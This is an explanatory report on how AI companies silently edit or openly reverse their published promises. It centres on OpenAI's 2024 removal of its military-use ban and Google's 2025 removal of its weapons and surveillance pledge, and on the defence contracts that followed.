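# Silent policy edits and announced reversals by AI companies

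## The promises AI companies publish and the ways they change them

A company makes a silent edit when it withdraws or weakens a published promise without telling readers it has done so. In an announced reversal, the company withdraws a promise and, without being prompted, says that the text has changed, names the promise and gives a reason.

AI companies have edited some of their published promises silently and announced the reversal of others, and many changes fall somewhere in between. The companies that come up most often are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three publish long statements about who may use their technology, what they will refuse to build and how they will test for dangers. Most of these statements have little legal force against the company, so anyone who wants to hold it to a promise starts from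 the published text. The company can rewrite that text in an afternoon, and later visitors to the web page see only the new version.

### Four kinds of document

The usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a company's AI systems, is the published document closest to a contract. Its readers are mostly customers and the developers who build products on the company's models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 model developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six companies explicitly prohibited disinformation, and only seven explicitly prohibited weapons-related uses. Companies make the rules binding by including them in their terms of service or model licences, and they can limit or ban accounts that break them.

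A customer who builds a forbidden product breaks the contract, but a company that decides to allow the product ordinarily breaks nothing. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI can also grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions. Changing the rules is easy because, as Klyman points out, developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give individual users 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially hurt them, while every other change takes effect when OpenAI posts it. Lifting a ban rarely hurts existing users in that sense, so a notice rule of this kind would miss most of the edits that outsiders care about, in which a company starts to allow something it used to forbid.

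A principles page is a looser, unsigned statement of what a company values and what it will not do, written for the public, the press and its own staff. Google published a well-known example in 2018, with seven objectives and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. Google called these "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions, but said in the same post that it was willing to adapt its approach over time. Both statements appear to have been sincere, and together they left Google free to rewrite the page whenever it liked. Some companies promise to be open about such changes. In a 2026 principles page, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

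Lists of voluntary commitments differ from both because the company makes the promises to a government, which keeps its own copy. Officials read them, as do journalists and researchers who compare companies. The best-known list dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. The companies agreed to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numerical values a model learns in training), and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and work on problems such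 as cancer and climate change. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September.

The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the companies' commitments more broadly than the full text does. According to the fact sheet, the companies would test their AI systems before release, with no limit on which systems. In the full text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Anyone who later accuses a company of breaking a commitment therefore has to decide which version to hold it to.

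Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), lawyers at Allen & Overy, concluded three days after the announcement that probably nobody could enforce the commitments directly, since they are neither a statute nor a regulation. When the presidency passed to Donald Trump, the companies could decide whether to keep them. Nvidia told FedScoop that its position on the commitments had not changed, and Scale AI said it intended to follow through.

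The other relevant list is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which came out of an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Its 16 original signatories include all seven companies that had gone to the White House the previous July. The signatories affirmed the eight earlier pledges in shorter form, so a company that takes down its White House list has still made much the same promises in Seoul. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting out the level of risk it would regard as intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

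The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about any changes to their approach, "including their reasons, through public updates". This is the nearest thing the industry has to an agreed standard for announcing a reversal, but it covers only how a company goes about meeting the Seoul outcomes. In practice, that mostly means its safety framework, not its usage policies or principles pages. The text mentions reasons but doesn't explicitly require a company to identify the pledge it has dropped.

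A company can't edit the government's copy of its voluntary commitments, but it can take down its own copy or stop mentioning them. Some companies continue to publicize their commitments. OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written ahead of the French summit of February 2025, that it remained committed to its promises from earlier summits. Anthropic keeps a current list of its voluntary commitments on its Transparency Hub, along with archived copies for each half-year since the start of 2025, so readers can check what has been added or removed.

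Safety frameworks, the most technical of the four, are companies' published plans for testing their most capable models for severe dangers and acting on the results. The typical framework defines a threshold, such as a model being able to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it. Safety researchers, regulators and some employees read these documents closely. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve addressed how the company would update the document.

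Those update clauses vary widely. In the version that METR quotes, Anthropic required its board of directors to approve changes in consultation with a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. It also promised to publish each new version before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log. OpenAI promised a review at least once a year, with an internal safety group recommending changes. The South Korean company Naver wrote only that it would update its framework continuously. Changing a framework therefore generally involves more people than changing a web page of principles, but these people all answer to the company or belong to its governance.

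Frameworks began as voluntary documents. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, and Anthropic has responded by keeping two. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy the law. Anthropic describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as still voluntary, and that policy may go beyond what the law requires. Two pledges from the same company on the same subject can therefore have different legal standing, depending on which document contains them.

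### What counts as an acknowledgment

A company fully acknowledges withdrawing a promise when it says that the text has changed, names the promise it withdrew, and gives a reason. If it does none of these, the change is a silent edit. If it does all three without being prompted, the change is an announced reversal. Anything else is a partial acknowledgment, such as a notice that says only "we have updated this page" or one that names the withdrawn promise but gives no reason.

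The most useful part of a change notice is the name of the pledge that changed. A reader who learns only that a page has changed still has to find an old copy and compare the two, and very few will. OpenAI's list of changes to its usage policy, which goes back to February 2021, includes both kinds of notice. In November 2022 the company wrote that it no longer required developers to register their applications, and explained what it would do instead to catch violations. This was a rule for customers rather than a pledge to the public, but readers could see exactly what had been removed. In October 2025 the company wrote that it had updated the policies "to reflect a universal set of policies" across its products. That is a reason of sorts, but readers can't tell from it which rules changed, or whether any did.

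A company that says it is "clarifying" a rule may be restating it, tightening it or loosening it, and readers can tell which only by checking the old text. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes two of its four items as clarifications. The notice is otherwise fairly open, since it summarises the changes and links to the previous version, and the company had posted a changelog entry a month before the changes took effect.

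Even a complete explanation is much weaker evidence that a company wants to be open if it comes only after a reporter asks about a withdrawn promise, because by then the change has been noticed. A company that explains a withdrawal on the day it happens has chosen to draw attention to it. Explanations given to reporters may also be incomplete. Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025) reports that when Agence France-Presse asked Google in February 2025 about its missing pledges on weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention them.

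A change to a company's published policy doesn't establish that its conduct changed. A company can delete a promise to test its models and keep testing them, or it can stop testing and leave the promise up, which comparing versions of the web page would not reveal. Outsiders can see the text far more easily than the conduct. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their usage policies, and a company can grant one partner an exception without changing the published rules. A deleted pledge is good evidence that a company no longer wants to be on record as having made it. Separate evidence, such as a contract or a product, is needed to show that the company has started doing what it once ruled out.

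### Captures, diffs, changelogs and redlines

A few terms from record-keeping come up in almost every case. A capture is a dated copy of a web page that an archive or tracker has saved. A diff is a comparison of two versions of a text that shows what the writer added and removed. In this invented example, the minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one:

```
- Customers may not use our models for surveillance.
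+ Customers may not use our models for unlawful surveillance.
```

Adding one word turns a ban on all surveillance into a ban on surveillance that was already illegal. Someone who reads only the new page would have no reason to suspect that the ban was once stricter.

A changelog is a company's own list of what it changed between versions of a document. A redline is a copy of the document that marks every deletion and insertion since the previous version. The company chooses what to include in a changelog and how to word it, so it can leave out a deleted pledge that a complete redline would show.

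Captures also show many changes that withdraw nothing. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents, compared copies of OpenAI's usage policy from 11 and 23 May 2026 and found changes to the page but none to its substantive rules. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for that month. Such an unlogged edit is not a silent edit as this report uses the term, because it weakened no promise.

### Why "quietly" settles little

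Headline writers often say that a company "quietly" changed its policy, but the word covers very different behaviour. In a 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the US Federal Trade Commission warned that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. The agency was concerned about something close to a silent edit, where a company adopts looser data practices and tells consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024).

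SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) calls the change quiet, although Google had put a dated note at the top of its 2018 post to tell readers that it had updated its principles and where to find the new ones. The note left out what Google had removed, so it was a partial and poor acknowledgment, but it still gave readers notice of the change.

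"Quietly" is used most loosely in coverage of OpenAI's principles page, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Kashmir Reader's *Sam Altman has five new principles for OpenAI* (2026) describes the company as quietly burying some of its oldest commitments, meaning those in the Charter it adopted in 2018. But Altman, the chief executive, signed and dated the page and published it on OpenAI's own site, and the press picked it up straight away, so "quietly" is wrong if it means "without publicity". The complaint makes more sense if it means that Altman never mentions the Charter, and so never says whether its commitments still stand. He admits to only one change of mind, calling OpenAI's old nervousness about releasing its GPT-2 model "a misplaced worry".

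## OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use, January 2024

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and dropped a ban on using its models for "military and warfare". In a notice on the page, the company called the new version clearer and did not mention the ban. Two days later, the news site The Intercept reported the deletion, and OpenAI began to explain it. OpenAI now supplies AI to the US military on classified networks, so readers may infer more from the edit than the evidence from that month supports.

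### The old rule and the new one

The old policy barred "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported. The new policy told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of the two versions. Reduced to the parts that matter here, the change looks like this:

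```
- No activity that has high risk of physical harm, including:
-   weapons development
-   military and warfare
+ Don't use our service to harm yourself or others,
+   for example to develop or use weapons
```

OpenAI kept the weapons clause and broadened it slightly to cover using weapons as well as developing them. The general rule changed from a ban on activities with a high risk of physical harm to a ban on using the service to harm someone. The new rule covered more kinds of harm but seems to have required a closer link between the use and the harm. No new clause replaced the ban on "military and warfare". On a plain reading, that ban had excluded a whole field of work, and without it a military could do anything another customer could.

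| Use | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a weapon | Barred | Barred |
| Using a weapon | Barred if military | Barred |
| Helping military analysts interpret data | Barred | Allowed, unless it counts as harming others |
| Writing routine software or processing purchase orders for a military | Barred | Allowed |
| Securing civilian software in a Pentagon project | Unclear | Allowed |

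The Information gave data analysis and coding as examples of work the military could now do with OpenAI's models. Uses that fall between office work and weapons are harder to classify. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support a military's operational systems as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined. She thought that distinction would be disingenuous, because command-and-control systems are part of how weapons work.

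### How the change came out

In its changelog entry for 10 January, OpenAI said it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". This was a partial acknowledgment. OpenAI disclosed that the text had changed and gave a general explanation, but it didn't mention the ban, so customers who read the entry had no reason to check the rules on military use.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first explained the change to The Intercept by saying that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, especially now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix wrote that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. When The Intercept asked whether this rule covered all military use, Felix declined to say. Felix said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure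 people, destroy property or break into computer systems, which left unclear whether other military uses were allowed.

OpenAI gave a second explanation in a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January. It said it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI gave a fuller statement to Engadget, which added it to *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* on 14 January. The company said it was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software that infrastructure and industry depend on. It said it had been unclear whether the old policy would have allowed this work under "military", so the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

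The two explanations are compatible, but only the second explains why OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare". OpenAI gave that reason after the deletion was in the news.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, explained the change in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She said OpenAI had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought would rule out uses they considered worthwhile. Makanju confirmed the DARPA work, mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, and said that the bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people remained. Altman took part in the same interview, but Bloomberg quotes him only on elections.

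Within six days, an OpenAI executive had publicly acknowledged the change, described the old ban and given a reason for lifting it. If the company had done this unprompted on 10 January, the change would have been an announced reversal.

### Was it a clarification?

The best argument for OpenAI's account is that the old policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. Fixing bugs in open-source software carries no such risk, even when the Pentagon is involved, so a careful reader could have concluded that the policy allowed the DARPA project. But the policy listed the military without any exception, so it could also have been read as банning the project. A company already working with a Pentagon agency would want to settle the question. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules so that its Defense Department work could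 proceed, amid confusion over whether that work broke them.

This is a good reason to change the rule, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to remove the whole ban. The uncertainty was about defensive and humanitarian work. The old policy is much harder to read as allowing a military intelligence agency to use ChatGPT in its analysis. In March 2023, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images and maps for the military and spy agencies, had already talked publicly about using technology like ChatGPT to help its analysts. For The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), reporters asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy, which at the time also banned "high risk government decision-making". Altman referred them to a spokesperson, who sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further, without saying that the ban was unclear.

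Makanju's phrase also fits badly with the claim that the old rule was ambiguous. If the rule was essentially a blanket prohibition, lifting it was a reversal. Makanju may have been speaking loosely in an interview and describing how other people read the rule. If so, OpenAI still knew that many people believed it had promised to stay out of military work, and those people most needed to hear that it no longer made that promise.

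In its clarification, OpenAI could have named the ban it removed. One more sentence in the changelog would have been enough to say that the company no longer banned all military use but still banned weapons work. OpenAI had written that kind of entry before, when it dropped the registration requirement for developers in November 2022.

OpenAI could also have kept the ban and added an exception for approved projects, which is roughly how its current policy works. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has prohibited customers from using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without its review and approval, and its changelog entry for that update mentions the approval requirement. A similar rule in 2024 would have allowed the DARPA project and made clear to readers that other military work needed permission.

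The 2024 rewrite did little to clarify which military uses OpenAI prohibited. Before the edit, a reader might have been unsure whether the ban covered defensive software, and afterwards an OpenAI spokesperson wouldn't say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI meant to hide the deletion. The rewrite changed much of the page, and most entries in the company's changelog are summaries of a line or two, so whoever wrote the January entry may have been summarizing the whole rewrite in the usual way. Even so, "clearer" does not adequately describe the removal of the military rule.

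### What the Pentagon could get through Microsoft

OpenAI's ban was weaker in practice than on paper because customers could also buy its models through Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which resells them on its Azure cloud service. When Microsoft opened that service to US government agencies in June 2023, an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon unit that gathers and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with OpenAI's models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Data Center Knowledge.

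In March 2026, Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with the Azure service in 2023, while the ban was in force. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which summarises that report, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say exactly when the Pentagon got access. These reports and the official's confirmation from 2023 make it likely that the Pentagon was using OpenAI models before OpenAI changed its policy, although the known use was experimental.

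At a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023, a Microsoft employee suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help train battle management systems, the software that commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate strikes. In The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), Microsoft said that this was only a potential use and that it had not begun such work. It also said that its own usage policies, not OpenAI's, would apply to any OpenAI tool the Pentagon bought through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and had no evidence that anyone had used its models this way.

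Poulson, the journalist who found the slides, questioned OpenAI and Microsoft about the mismatch for *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*. A month before the seminar, the presenter had said on a podcast that Microsoft let federal customers opt out of some of its safeguards on OpenAI's models. OpenAI told Poulson that it did not offer opt-outs from its own usage policies and referred questions about Microsoft's policies to Microsoft. OpenAI also declined to say roughly when military and intelligence agencies had first used the Azure service. Microsoft would not comment on whether its military customers were breaking OpenAI's ban.

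By Microsoft's account of its terms, OpenAI's policy page did not apply to sales through Azure, so the edit mattered most for OpenAI's direct dealings with the military. Someone who read the page in 2023 would still reasonably have believed that the Pentagon could not use GPT-4.

### Military work since the edit

Sales through Microsoft continued. In September 2024, US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across most of Africa, sought to buy Azure services that included OpenAI's tools for less than $15 million. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) described it as the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's products by a US combatant command. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

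An Associated Press investigation found that the Israeli military had also bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 reached nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of October 2023. The war explains this peak much better than OpenAI's edit two months earlier, which changed a page that didn't govern the sales. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

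OpenAI set out its position in October 2024, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. The company described its work with DARPA and the US Agency for International Development, and suggested that its models could help with logistics, translation and reducing civilian harm (OpenAI, 2024). It repeated that its policies forbade using the technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, but did not mention that they had also forbidden military use until January 2024.

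Direct Pentagon contracts followed in June 2025, when OpenAI announced a pilot programme with the Defense Department's AI office, worth up to $200 million. Google, xAI and Anthropic made similar deals that year, for uses that included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified work, with safeguards that would support "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing people briefed on the decision, that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept it, and that the model's standard safeguards would stay in place, so it could still refuse some requests. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by the end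 of August the Pentagon was opening the service to its workforce of about 3 million.

The larger step was an agreement of 27 February 2026 to put OpenAI's models on classified military networks. OpenAI announced it hours after talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company lists three uses it will not allow:

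- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring

The contract language that OpenAI published is more qualified than this list. It permits the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so the limit depends on what those rules require. OpenAI says the contract ties these limits to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen them. The published excerpt gives the date of one directive on autonomous weapons, but its clause on human control refers to law and policy only in general terms.

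OpenAI also relies on practical controls. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, keeps control of its own safety systems, and involves staff with security clearances. During the negotiations, Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to Fortune (2026).

After criticism of the surveillance terms, the two sides added language on 2 March stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that the word "intentionally" left the military an easy excuse. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that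 only releasing the contract could settle what it allowed. OpenAI had published excerpts and declined to release the rest.

Documents obtained later under freedom of information law made the dispute harder to resolve. One contract document described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. The government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the version signed on 27 February. The Intercept, which supplied much of the evidence in this case, has been suing OpenAI over the use of its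 articles since February 2024, a month after it reported the policy edit.

In July 2026 OpenAI loosened its public position again. When it removed the ban in January 2024, it had assured reporters that nobody could use its tools to harm people. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announced new principles for this work. They accept that some protective uses involve force, and do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or help with choosing targets. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. OpenAI calls the principles "an evolution in our approach" and attributes the change to better AI, better safeguards and a changed threat environment. OpenAI was more open than in January 2024, since it publicized the change and gave reasons, but its acknowledgment was still partial. The announcement compares the principles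 with the February agreement but not with the 2024 assurance or the earlier ban.

### Effect and intent

OpenAI could hardly have held a contract to build prototypes for "warfighting" while banning "military and warfare" use. But these events don't show that the edit caused the contracts. OpenAI could have lifted the ban in 2025, when the contract was on offer, or made an exception for the Pentagon. Google removed its own weapons pledge in February 2025, before that year's contracts but more than a year after OpenAI's change.

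OpenAI's statements from January 2024 are better evidence of what it wanted at the time than its later contracts are. The statements show that it wanted to do some defence work, starting with cybersecurity. They don't show that it planned classified deployments or targeting, and some later evidence suggests it didn't. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had initially held back from classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. That account flatters the company, but it is consistent with Albergotti's report that OpenAI deliberated internally for a long time over an unclassified product. The classified agreement also followed a breakdown in Anthropic's negotiations that OpenAI could not have planned for two years earlier.

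The most useful evidence on whether OpenAI meant the deletion to go unnoticed is that Altman and the company's press office had been asked about the ban in spring 2023, so senior people knew that journalists were watching it. That makes an innocent oversight less likely, though the person who wrote the changelog entry may not have known about those questions. But anyone hoping to hide the change also had reason to expect The Intercept to find it, as it did in two days.

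## Google's removal of its weapons and surveillance pledge, February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google removed a list of four kinds of AI application that it had promised in 2018 not to pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Two senior executives published a blog post the same day explaining why the company was updating its AI principles. That was more than OpenAI had done a year earlier, when it dropped its military ban with one vague line in a changelog. But Google's executives did not mention the list, and reporters discovered the removal by comparing the page with older copies.

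### Project Maven and the 2018 list

Google made the pledge under pressure from staff over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). TechSpot reported over 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. Google then said it would not renew the contract. About a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the principles, according to *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (AFP, 2018).

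After seven objectives, Pichai listed four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue":

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks)
2. weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help someone injure them
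3. tools for collecting or using information in surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms"
4. anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In the same post, Pichai said that Google would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In December 2022, with the pledge still in place, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract, according to The Next Web.

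The pledge cost Google some business. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company's AI lab that year over its military work, credits the principles with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. Google never called the list permanent. A later copy, in Google's *AI Principles*, ended with the warning that "this list may evolve" as the company gained experience.

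### What replaced the list

The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. None of them rules out a particular use. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who was then DeepMind's chief executive, introduced them in Google's *Responsible AI*. Parts of the old list survive in their post in a weaker form:

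| 2018 list | February 2025 post |
|---|---|
| Where there is a material risk of harm, go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the potential risks |
| No weapons | No equivalent |
| No surveillance that violates international norms | No specific equivalent |
| No technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights | Stay consistent with international law and human rights |

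The main change is that Google can now weigh a weapons project as it would any other, whereas the 2018 text ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits. Manyika and Hassabis added that Google would consider whether a job needed custom research or could use widely available general-purpose technology. They also pointed to the company's terms of use, whose prohibitions include illegal uses. Those terms restrict Google's customers, while the 2018 list restricted Google itself.

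Google could argue that the surveillance clause had become redundant, since surveillance that violates international norms will usually violate human rights principles too. The same argument doesn't work for weapons, because international law permits most of them. Google could respect that law and still build many weapons that the old list excluded.

### Which parts of an acknowledgment Google gave

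Manyika and Hassabis wrote that Google was updating its AI principles, in a section of their post headed "Updating AI Principles". They also gave reasons for the update, but they never named the pledge that Google was dropping. The post does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance", or refer to a list of excluded applications. It is therefore a partial acknowledgment, with two of the three parts, and Google appears to have published it without being asked.

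The omission may be partly due to how companies write such posts. This one also presented Google's annual responsibility report and a new version of its safety framework, and it listed three features of the new framework without saying whether anything had been removed. The authors may have thought of the whole post as a list of what was new. Even so, the section on the principles is the longest in the post and had plenty of room for a sentence about the old list. Google had presented that list as a set of limits on itself, and a reader who saw only the three new headings would not know that those limits had been removed.

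*Talk Is Easy* (Pillai, 2025) reported that Google added the note above Pichai's 2018 post on the same day. The note read "We've made updates to our AI Principles", according to Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance*. Google left the original text underneath, so readers who opened the current version could compare the two. That counts in the company's favour, but the word "updates" gave readers little reason to compare them.

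Journalists documented the removal of Google's pledge within hours. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) relied on screenshots of the old page, and Maruf, in *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*, used a copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The pledge was still online the week before, according to TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*. TechCrunch credits Bloomberg with noticing the change first, while Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* credits The Washington Post.

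When reporters called, Google sent Bloomberg and TechCrunch the same blog post it had sent Agence France-Presse, rather than supplying what the post left out. A spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about the company's policies on weapons and surveillance, according to a press report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. This refusal is stronger evidence of reluctance than the wording of the post, because whoever drafted the post may not have thought about the old list, while the spokesperson had just been asked about it. OpenAI disclosed less than Google at first, but one of its executives publicly described its old ban within six days.

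### Do the reasons explain the reversal?

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for revising the principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used. Governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could draw on. The two also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said they believed democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

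The strongest point in Google's defense is that the last two reasons make little sense except as reasons for lifting the ban on weapons. A company doesn't need an argument about rival powers to justify bold innovation. Anyone who remembered the 2018 list could work out what Google was explaining. The report that OODA Loop excerpted described the post in similar terms, as a case for companies in democratic countries serving national security clients.

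Hassabis was more direct ten days later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said capable models were now so widely available, from both Chinese and Western developers, that much of the technology had become a commodity. He added that democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited, for example in defending against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. He still thought nobody should have lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, though he noted that some countries were building them.

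Together, the post and the interview explain fairly well why Google wanted to do more defence work. They explain the change to the surveillance clause less well, since competition with authoritarian states is an odd reason to stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms. The explanation also makes sense only to readers who already know about the list. Someone who first read Google's principles in 2025 would learn that the company supports national security but not that it had once promised not to build weapons.

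Human rights groups objected mostly to the decision itself. Human Rights Watch (2025) quoted the lines about global competition and democratic values, said that Google was giving less weight to the effect of its technology on human rights, and predicted "a race to the bottom". It evidently read the lines as a bad defence of the reversal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google had avoided describing the change that way, and a company can update its principles without breaking a promise.

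Turner's criticism is about candour. In an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Time asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, given that DeepMind's technology was now sold to militaries including those of the United States and Israel. He replied that Google had "updated things recently", partly because the world had become more dangerous, and added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." Turner points out that Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the new principles, which no longer included the bans on weapons and surveillance, and argues that he can't have removed the bans and left the principles unchanged.

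Hassabis may have meant that Google still applies the same basic test. He told Axios that the benefits of a project "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm", and Google used nearly the same words in 2018. On this view, the old list only recorded the test's results at the time, and those results changed as circumstances changed. Turner replies that a principle is meant to bind people before a hard case arrives, because the benefits may then seem to justify an exception, and that nobody can violate a principle of deciding each case as it comes up.

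The 2018 text supports Turner. Google introduced the four exclusions as applying "in addition to the above objectives", and the first objective already included weighing benefits against risks. So the bans on weapons and surveillance further limited what Google would do, whatever the result of that weighing. Removing the bans changed the principles, even if the people applying the principles had the same values as before.

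### Military agreements since the revision

Google, like OpenAI, signed a Pentagon contract in 2025. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its AI service for staff, with Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 Google made Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks with less supervision, available to the Pentagon's workforce on unclassified systems, as The Next Web reports.

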